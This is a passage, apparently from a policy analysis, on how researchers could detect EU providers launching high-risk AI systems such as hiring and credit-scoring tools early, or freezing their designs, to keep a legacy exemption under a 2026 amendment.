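No one can yet tell whether companies have been launching high-risk systems early since the amendment became law in July 2026. The EU does not count launches, and providers will not have to list legacy systems in its planned database. Any rush is also likely to come later, in the last few months before the cut-off, because a company gets the same exemption by launching in November 2027 as by launching in November 2026.

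A jump in new hiring and credit-scoring tools in autumn 2027, followed by a drop in early 2028, would suggest that companies were launching early to get the exemption, provided that AI products that are not high-risk showed no similar pattern. A rise in launches alone would be weak evidence, because the use of AI is growing quickly anyway. Researchers could collect launch dates from company announcements and software marketplaces, and compare them with launch dates for the same products in the United States, where the cut-off does not apply.

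Evidence that companies are freezing their designs would take longer to appear. Researchers could check providers' release notes to see whether updates to legacy tools become smaller or less frequent after December 2027, and could compare the products on sale with those in the EU database. If 200 tools for ranking applicants are on sale in 2029 but only 80 are registered, many of the others are probably legacy systems, although some providers may have broken the law.
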